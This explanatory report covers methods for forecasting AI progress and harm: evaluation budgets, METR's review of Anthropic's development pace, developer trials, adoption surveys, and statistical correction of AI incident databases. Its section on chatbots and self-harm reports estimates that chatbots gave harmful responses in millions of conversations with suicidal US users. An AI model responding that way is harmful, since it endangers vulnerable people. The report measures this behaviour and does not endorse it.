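Limited testing budgets can also cause delay. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who want to know when AI crosses a danger threshold but can't afford all the test tasks they need.

The simulation starts from METR's early data. Each model has a logistic success curve of fixed steepness, and its time horizon doubles every seven months. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, evaluators test the current model. An ideal evaluation includes every difficulty from tasks the model solves 90% of the time to tasks it solves 10% of the time. Running the AI on a task costs about twice as much when the task takes a person twice as long. If difficulty is measured in doublings of human time, with $r$ tasks per doubling, the cost of an evaluation from difficulty $b$ to difficulty $u$ is

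$$C = \frac{r\,(2^u - 2^b)}{\ln 2}.$$

Nearly all of this cost comes from the hardest tasks. The top doubling in task length accounts for about half, so evaluators who lose half their budget lose only that doubling, and those who lose 90% lose a little more than three doublings. But the tasks needed also get longer as models improve. If their length doubles every seven months, the cost of an ideal evaluation rises about 380-fold in five years, and a fixed budget covers a shrinking share of it.

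Bova assumes that evaluators drop the hardest tasks first and compares two ways of judging the results. The first is a weighted score, similar to common practice, that sums success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. The second is METR's method of fitting a logistic curve and reading off the time horizon. The threshold is a horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days.

With close to a full budget, both methods detected the crossing. As the budget shrank, the weighted score detected it late and increasingly often failed to detect it before 2030. The logistic method detected it on time even under large budget cuts.

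Suppose a model at the threshold solves 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Its weighted score is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.2, and the evaluators set their alarm at that score. If they can no longer afford to run the hard tasks, the same model scores only 1.9, and the alarm goes off only when a later model solves about 94% of easy tasks and 63% of medium ones. If they drop the medium tasks as well, the highest possible score is 1 and the alarm can never go off. By contrast, a logistic fit to the easy and medium tasks still puts the threshold model's 50% point at medium difficulty.

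The simulation favours the logistic method because Bova generated the successes and failures from logistic curves. Real data may not follow such curves, as Fithian's flat stretch suggests. Even when they do, estimating a horizon from tasks that are mostly too easy gives a wide range, such as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The simulation's result still gives evaluators good reason to record how hard each task is and to avoid comparing a score with an alarm level set for a different mix of tasks. It also means that a dangerous-capability score below its threshold is weak reassurance if the evaluators have cut the hardest tasks.

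### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 contains the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of AI progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say the report matters because details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies themselves.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

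The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index is less prone to saturation than a single test because harder tests can be added to it. However, METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

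That interval reflects the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are. When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of starting point also matters. Months before METR's report, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that Anthropic's own calculation gave 1.86 if the trend changed with the release of Opus 4.5. At that stage the scores had followed a straight line until a single model, Mythos Preview, scored far above it. The later, unreleased models in METR's data were evidence against a jump followed by a return to the old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately faster pace also fitted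 well.

| Way of measuring | Pace after the change, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figures, change at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos plus a new slope | 1.63 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In an earlier discussion of a similar difference between Anthropic's index and Epoch's, Todd suspected that Anthropic's contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, the two indices measure different abilities, and averaging them would hide that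 difference.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. This wider range is a better guide than the interval around 1.9 because it allows for errors that affect every analysis.

The evidence on how much of the speed-up comes from AI is weaker. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build each model. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one interviewee named hiring as perhaps the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

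That percentage applies only to the additional pace. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would give about 1.7 times the old pace. AI alone would give 1.2 times the old pace if the total were 1.4 and its share were half, and 2.6 times if the total were 3 and its share were 80%. All of these results are compatible with what METR published, and a forecaster should use the whole range in later calculations.

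One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried many more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs of this.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A figure of 12 seems to contradict a doubling of overall progress, but Cotra shows that the two may fit together:

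1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half, and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total means that algorithms must improve three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same experiments takes nine times as much work, because the output grows with the square root of the work.
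3. Easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

The polls are therefore not absurd, but the agreement only weakly confirms them, because Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on the shares assumed for researchers' work and experiments. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the output would take only about five times as much work.

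Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the evidence that rules out faster growth in compute. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers can check the index's curve, but they must rely mostly on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. METR added that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

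These redactions are less damaging than the selective reporting in the earlier example, where a laboratory publishes only the best of its ten tests. METR chose its own conclusions and could say where they depended on hidden material, so Anthropic controlled only the supporting evidence. Some selection remained possible. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that criticising the redactions might lose it future access, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

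### Trials with real developers

A company's pace of research is only indirect evidence of how AI affects ordinary work. Randomised trials measure that effect most directly. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

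A follow-up study used newer models, and METR concluded in February 2026 that these did speed developers up. The raw results suggested speed-ups of about 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought the true figure was probably higher, because some developers expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, so they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study.

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks. With AI, 50 of them take 20 minutes each and the other 50 take 54. The average is 37 minutes, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If the developer withholds from the trial 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining 60 average about 48 minutes, and the measured speed-up is only 1.24 times. As AI gets better, people will withhold more tasks, so the bias grows along with the true speed-up. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one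 task a poor measure of their output. METR judged that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

Trials also go out of date, since the models in them may be a year old by the time the results appear. The slowdown in early 2025 and the speed-up in the follow-up involved different models, so they don't conflict. The older result still shows that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed, because that finding is about people.

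### Surveys, code and revenue

Surveys are quicker and cheaper. Introducing its own survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately, so METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work produced. Someone who finishes a low-value task five times faster has gained less than the speed suggests, especially if they would not otherwise have done it.

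Small reporting errors can also matter. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field. How much weight the lack of reports deserves depends on how quickly one would have appeared.

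Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a personal note, Kwa (2026) estimated what the figure would imply for researchers, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Every economic model Kwa tried gave an uplift of more than two times from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is hard to defend if AI writes longer code than people do.

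Revenue is evidence of AI's usefulness that doesn't rely on users' estimates of how much faster they work. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and customers wouldn't keep increasing their spending that much on something useless. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research, and customers may pay for experiments that later disappoint. Rising revenue is therefore good evidence that use is spreading, but weaker evidence of how much each user gains.

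Wider surveys show use spreading more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

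These figures have different denominators. A firm counts as a user in the first even if only one department uses AI, and many employees use AI at firms that may not consider themselves users. McKinsey's question is also poorly suited to tracking change, because a company that gained 1% in profit last year and 10% this year gives the same answer both times. The share could therefore stay flat while the total effect grew.

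### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Capability scores have risen much faster than measured effects on work. Both measurements can be right, because the effect on work also depends on how many people use AI. If 16% of workers use AI daily and save a fifth of their time, the total saving is about 3% of all working time. A new model that doubles each user's saving raises the total to only about 6% until more people adopt it. Wider adoption may take years because firms have to change their procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

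Reliability widens the difference between capability tests and deployment data. If AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. A benchmark on single steps would show a rise of nine points, while AI would go from being of little use for the whole job to being useful. Employers may therefore see little benefit for a long time and then a great deal within a few model generations.

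In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation from benchmarks to METR's scale gave the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Comparing the same models lowers the ratios to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

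Slow adoption is unlikely to explain this, since these are AI companies using their own products. Naam's explanation is that real work is messy, while benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a computer can mark. METR similarly reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular programming test, would not be good enough for a project to accept.

Naam's argument is open to several objections, some of which the essay discusses. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement by METR. Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be well ahead. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil. If 15% are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will look very short however capable it is. Impossible requests don't explain the slow growth since June as easily, unless people started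 giving the models harder requests as the models improved.

One interpretation of the gap is that real-world effects lag capability tests by a year or two, and the slower evidence will catch up. The revised developer trial and rising revenue support this. So do METR's findings at Anthropic, because adoption is no longer much of an obstacle there. If this interpretation is right, a forecaster should put more weight on tests and treat low profit figures as out of date.

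In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that the poor results METR reported on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

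Later data could help decide between these readings. If the gap is mainly a delay, firms that have used the same model for two years should be getting much more from it than firms that have just started. If the gap comes from open-ended work, even long-standing users should see large gains only on the parts of their work that are easy to check. Researchers couldn't detect either result from a survey of only whether firms use AI, so they would need to follow the same firms over time and record which models they use.

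The right weights for capability tests and deployment data also depend on the harm. A criminal who wants to use AI to break into a computer doesn't need the average firm to adopt it, and a break-in has a clear test of success, so benchmark results bear on that risk almost immediately. The number of people harmed by bad medical advice from chatbots depends much more on how many people ask for it. A survey showing that only 16% of employees use AI daily therefore doesn't justify lowering both estimates.

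## AI incident reports: correcting for delay, use and media attention

In any database of AI incidents, the most recent months look safer than they were, because some reports haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists call this problem *right truncation*. On any given day, the data leave out every event whose reporting delay is longer than the time since it happened. Insurers have the same problem, because they must set money aside for damage that customers have suffered but not yet claimed for.

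### The reporting triangle

Suppose 40 incidents happen every month. A database receives 25% of them within one month, 50% within two, 80% within three and all of them within four. At the end of November, its entries look like this:

| Month of the incident | Arrived in first month | Second | Third | Fourth | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| September | 10 | 10 | 12 | | 32 |
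| October | 10 | 10 | | | 20 |
| November | 10 | | | | 10 |

The filled cells form a *reporting triangle*. The totals fall from 40 to 10 in three months, although the true number hasn't changed. To correct them, an analyst divides each total by the share of reports that should have arrived by now: 32/0.8, 20/0.5 and 10/0.25 all equal 40.

Analysts have to estimate these shares from older months. The chain-ladder method, which *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) traces to insurance, does this by comparing successive totals for the same month. August's total doubled in the second month, then grew by a factor of 1.6 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth. Multiplying November's 10 by all three factors gives 40 again. *Nowcast-It* uses a related actuarial method from 1986, which researchers have applied to HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19.

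The corrected figures are all 40, but November's is much less reliable than September's. If $N$ incidents happened, a share $p$ should have arrived, and each delay is independent of the others, the typical error of the corrected figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N(1-p)}{p}}.$$

With 40 incidents, that is about 3 for September, 6 for October and 11 for November. One extra report of a November incident raises the estimate for that month by four. If no reports have arrived, simple division gives an estimate of zero, even when only a small share of incidents is expected to have been reported by then.

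The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the shares exactly. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, measure uncertainty more directly by rerunning the method as if on many past dates and comparing each estimate with the eventual count. On German COVID-19 hospital data, their 95% ranges contained 96% of the outcomes.

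The newest count can be so incomplete that using it makes an estimate worse. Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts under heterogeneous reporting delays*, found that only 7.6% of bird flu outbreaks were visible at the end of the week in which they began. Dividing the partial count by that share to estimate the total would multiply its random fluctuations by 13. For the newest week, a neural network that used the partial count scored 24.7% worse than a matching network that ignored it. With one more week of reports it scored 3.3% better, and with three more weeks 56.5% better. An analyst should therefore rely mostly on counts from earlier months at first and give the new reports more weight as they arrive.

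### When the delays change

Suppose journalists start covering AI incidents faster, so that 40% reach the database within a month instead of 25%. November's total is then 16, and dividing it by the old share gives 64 incidents when only 40 occurred, so the correction replaces a false collapse with a false surge. If the database's editors fall behind and only 15% arrive within a month, the total is 6 and the same correction gives 24, which is too low.

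The next month's reports help distinguish faster reporting from more incidents. If 64 incidents happened in November and the delays are unchanged, about 16 more reports of those incidents should arrive in December. If reporting has only sped up, fewer should arrive, because many that would have come in December already came in November. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise in the latest month should write down how many late reports to expect under each explanation, then compare those numbers with how many arrive.

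Analysts can also estimate delays from recent months only, but this leaves them with less data. Halving the data made Johnson and colleagues' score 8% worse, and doubling it improved the score by 6%. Neither setting was better on every date, because longer histories also contain outdated delays. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) allows the delay distribution to change over time.

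None of these methods can recover incidents that nobody ever reports. Xiang and Zhu deleted a quarter of the events in a simulation before they could be reported, and no correction based on the remaining records could recover them. The triangle in the example restores 40 incidents because all 40 are eventually reported. If those 40 are only 30% of the real total, about 133 incidents happened. If the share ever reported then rises to 45%, the corrected count rises to 60 with no change in harm.

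### How incidents enter the databases

The two best-known public sources are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

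Much of this difference comes from how the two databases collect incidents. People send articles to the AIID, and editors group them into incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so a few people's reading habits and spare time can affect the count. The OECD monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. It groups articles over four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later may appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases of chatbot-related self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching OECD entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

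An incident must pass six stages to reach either database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, only 12% enter the database. If that share rises to 80% at every stage, 26% do, and the recorded total more than doubles even if the true number stays the same.

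Recorded incidents are therefore the product of three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share recorded}.$$

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If the number of reported incidents doubles, use may have doubled, or each use may have become twice as dangerous. The doubling is equally likely under either explanation, so on its own it gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

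Media attention affects the share of incidents that get recorded, and the databases can also increase that attention. In early 2026 the AIID's blog described deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated imitations of real people, as a default business model. Four days later the *Guardian* reported, citing a "study", that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. A forecaster who treated the database and the newspaper as independent sources would have counted the same evidence twice.

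### A test on self-driving cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether statistical corrections can turn AIID records into a measure of risk. It corrects incident counts for delay, exposure and media attention, then assigns each month to one of six phases. The phases run from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to harm that is now rare because safeguards work.

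Self-driving cars are a good test of these corrections because researchers can check the results against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

The AIID contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late reports account for most of that average. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The median delay is then $e^{2.84}$, or about 17 days. The share of incidents reported within $t$ days is

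$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - 2.84}{2.59}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 59% after 30 days, 82% after 180 days and 88% after a year.

The resulting series had little in common with California's collision records. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 shared months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

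Correcting for delay couldn't have fixed this. The series arranges incidents by the date they happened, so a late report about a crash in 2020 is added to 2020. By 2025 nearly all the reports about 2020 had arrived, and the correction changed only the last six months of a series more than ten years long. Shifting one series against the other didn't help much either. The highest correlation, at a lag of two months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The main problem was which crashes became news. California recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents.

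This test of the AIID is somewhat harsh. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 7% of them, the correlation between the two counts would still be only about 0.4. The AIID also had no incidents in 54% of the shared months, and the method assigns those months to a phase that never occurs in California's records. The phases could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months, which limits kappa to about 0.4. The AIID series also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even with these allowances, the observed figures are low.

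The suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how news coverage can reverse an apparent trend. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company stopped operating. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But average risk in the AIID was 0.37 standard deviations higher over the next six months than over the previous six, a rise that Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was far from statistically significant and may have been chance, but anyone relying on the AIID would still have missed a large drop in collisions.

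Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the incident reports and decide on the phase themselves, with statistics as an aid. Their conference abstract likewise describes the framework as a way to structure expert judgement rather than replace it. They tried this approach on the California incidents, excluding the Tesla cases. From the reports, they identified the main changes as Waymo's first recorded incident there in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is promising, but the test was not blind, because the history of both companies was already well known, and no independent panel repeated it.

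### Dividing by miles driven

From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents and test cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, halving over the four years.

Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving, not more dangerous cars. But the evidence that the rate fell is weak. If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this large about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California. If companies expand elsewhere, incidents there will raise the apparent Californian rate.

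Better data support the same conclusion more strongly. Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reported crashes per million miles.

The mileage for 2025 is the least certain figure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the total published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If the true share was 68%, the 2025 rate would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and if it was 49%, about 4.4. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell with either share. Three people worked on both this paper and the one by Abraham and colleagues, but the crash data are new, so the agreement between the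 papers is still some evidence.

### Deepfakes and the date of the break

Nobody counts how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues replaced miles driven with the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. They measured media attention by Google searches for "deepfake".

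Delay was a minor problem here. The AIID had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, and since 2021 the median delay had been one day. Within four months, 97.7% of incidents had been recorded. Abraham and colleagues then fitted a regression in which the expected number of incidents $\mu_t$ depends on time, attention and exposure:

$$\ln \mu_t = a + b_1 t + b_2 t^2 + b_3\,\text{attention}_t + \ln(\text{exposure}_t).$$

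Excess risk here is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and expected numbers. An algorithm divided this series into segments with different averages, with a penalty for each additional segment. It found a rise in March 2022, and excess risk stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. The raw counts stayed near zero throughout 2022 and surged only in 2023, so the adjusted series appears to have shown the rise almost a year earlier.

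That warning is based on very few incidents. From October 2021 to December 2022, the AIID recorded about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, or roughly ten in all. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 a month looks as large as a rise from 30 to 70, but the smaller rise could easily be chance. Most months before 2022 had no incidents, and because zero has no logarithm, the analyst has to substitute another value for those months.

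The date of the break also depends on the settings:

| Setting | Start of the high-risk period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months (robustness check) | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty, giving five segments | January 2023 |

The robustness check in the third row uses the same half-life and penalty as the main analysis but gives a date six months earlier. Abraham and colleagues rightly say that a change from few incidents to many appears under all these settings, but the date of that change is much less certain. They connect March 2022 with the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, yet in their appendix they describe Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023.

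GitHub stars are also a doubtful measure of use. Suppose people make four times as many deepfakes as before and harm per deepfake stays the same, so incidents quadruple. If the number of stars only doubles, the adjusted risk will appear to have doubled. The adjusted risk can also look too low if stars grow faster than use. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the excess risk was close to average because the stars had multiplied too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had grown faster than use.

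Adjusting incident counts for attention can understate harm if the harm itself caused some of the attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although this estimate was not statistically significant. Some of those incidents may have entered the AIID because people were looking for them. But a serious deepfake scandal also makes people search for "deepfake". Pollsters ran a similar risk of overcorrecting in 2026 when they filtered out enthusiastic voters.

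The choice of threshold also affects the labels. When Abraham and colleagues applied the threshold from the self-driving study to deepfakes, the share of months they would call endemic rose from 42% to 81%, and those months included years with one incident every five months. They label the period since March 2022 "mitigated" in their six-phase scheme but "unmitigated" in the simpler scheme in their main text, so a policymaker who saw only the label could draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on the scheme. They chose "unmitigated" because they had found no measure that had structurally reduced deepfake risk.

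The same shortage of incidents undermines the paper's estimates of what policies achieved. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 with the three months after, and reported a large and statistically significant fall in risk. At the rates in their data, those six months together would contain one or two incidents.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

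Mengesha and colleagues start from a narrow question instead of a database. The analyst states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings;
2. a combination of indirect measures;
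3. a range from experts, if no usable figures exist;
4. no estimate at all, if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The final step compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure. If both are rising, the harm is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when harm per unit is rising and "receding" when harm per unit is also falling. If the analyst can't establish either trend, the case is "unclassifiable".

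In the main example, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users talked to them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They couldn't work this out from the incident databases. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 2025 entries summarised very large numbers of cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of cases they described rose at least 5,000-fold.

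Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They inferred from OpenAI's published test results that its models responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots and combined them with estimates of the number of US users.

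| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the classification is "mitigating". To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

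These weights are not ordinary probabilities. With the same inputs, the harm rate falls by more than 5% in about 82% of random draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. Because the draws disagree about the direction, the method is designed to move some of that weight to "unclassifiable". A forecaster who wants the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation should start from 82% rather than 58.6%.

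Even the 82% figure depends on treating errors in harm and exposure as independent. They aren't, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If they overestimated the number of users, both totals are too high by the same factor and the rate is unaffected. The result therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results, which come from unusually difficult conversations and may not apply to ordinary ones or to other companies' products. If other chatbots had a third of the traffic and didn't improve at all, the overall share of harmful responses in 2025 would have been about 42%, still well below 60%.

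Comparing whole years also hides changes within each year. In January 2024, by these estimates, 34 million people in the US used chatbots each week. At 0.15% and a failure rate of 60%, about 31,000 of them a week received a harmful response. By December 2025 there were 243 million users, but with a failure rate of 8% the number was about 29,000. The annual totals show harm rising, but the monthly assumptions behind them imply that it peaked in July 2025 and then fell to roughly its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect such a reversal. A forecast for 2026 based on the 2025 total would start from an outdated rate.

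### When the evidence supports no answer

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the data they used, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who supplied the data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there is no usable measure of exposure either.

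They also declined to classify investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report included a count of those that mentioned AI, which was about 4,400. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation, and scammers don't publish how many people they approach.

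The refusal to classify contrasts with the phase that Abraham and colleagues confidently assign to deepfakes as a whole. They could divide the incident count by GitHub stars, but getting a number that way wouldn't make stars a meaningful denominator. For a forecaster, "unclassifiable" means that these incident counts should barely change an estimate of danger per use. The danger could still be changing, just as something could have happened during the month of silence in the earlier example.

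### Forecasting the number of incidents

Abraham and colleagues also forecast deepfake incidents for the 12 months after September 2025, using three standard methods.

| Method | Forecast per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, which tends to return to the long-run average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA, which projects from recent values and errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet, which extends the recent trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

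The lowest and highest ranges don't overlap. Each range covers only the uncertainty within one method, but most of the uncertainty is about whether growth will continue, level off or reverse. The data don't support the average of the three, 9.3 a month, as a compromise. It is below the 13.2 a month recorded in the last eight months of the series, and it is unlikely under two of the three methods. Their self-driving forecast of 0.8 incidents a month has a range from −0.9 to 2.5, although a count can't be negative.

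Longer forecasts are even more sensitive to changes in reporting. If recorded incidents grow by 50% a year, they will increase 7.6-fold in five years. But if the share of incidents that reach the database also doubles in that time, from 10% to 20%, the true number increases only 3.8-fold. That share can't grow past 100%, so extending a past trend may overstate even the future number of recorded incidents.

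Such forecasts can still help a database's editors decide how many people they need, or help a regulator estimate how many reports will arrive. Because they predict the number of reports, a forecaster who wants to use them as evidence of harm has to forecast exposure and reporting separately.

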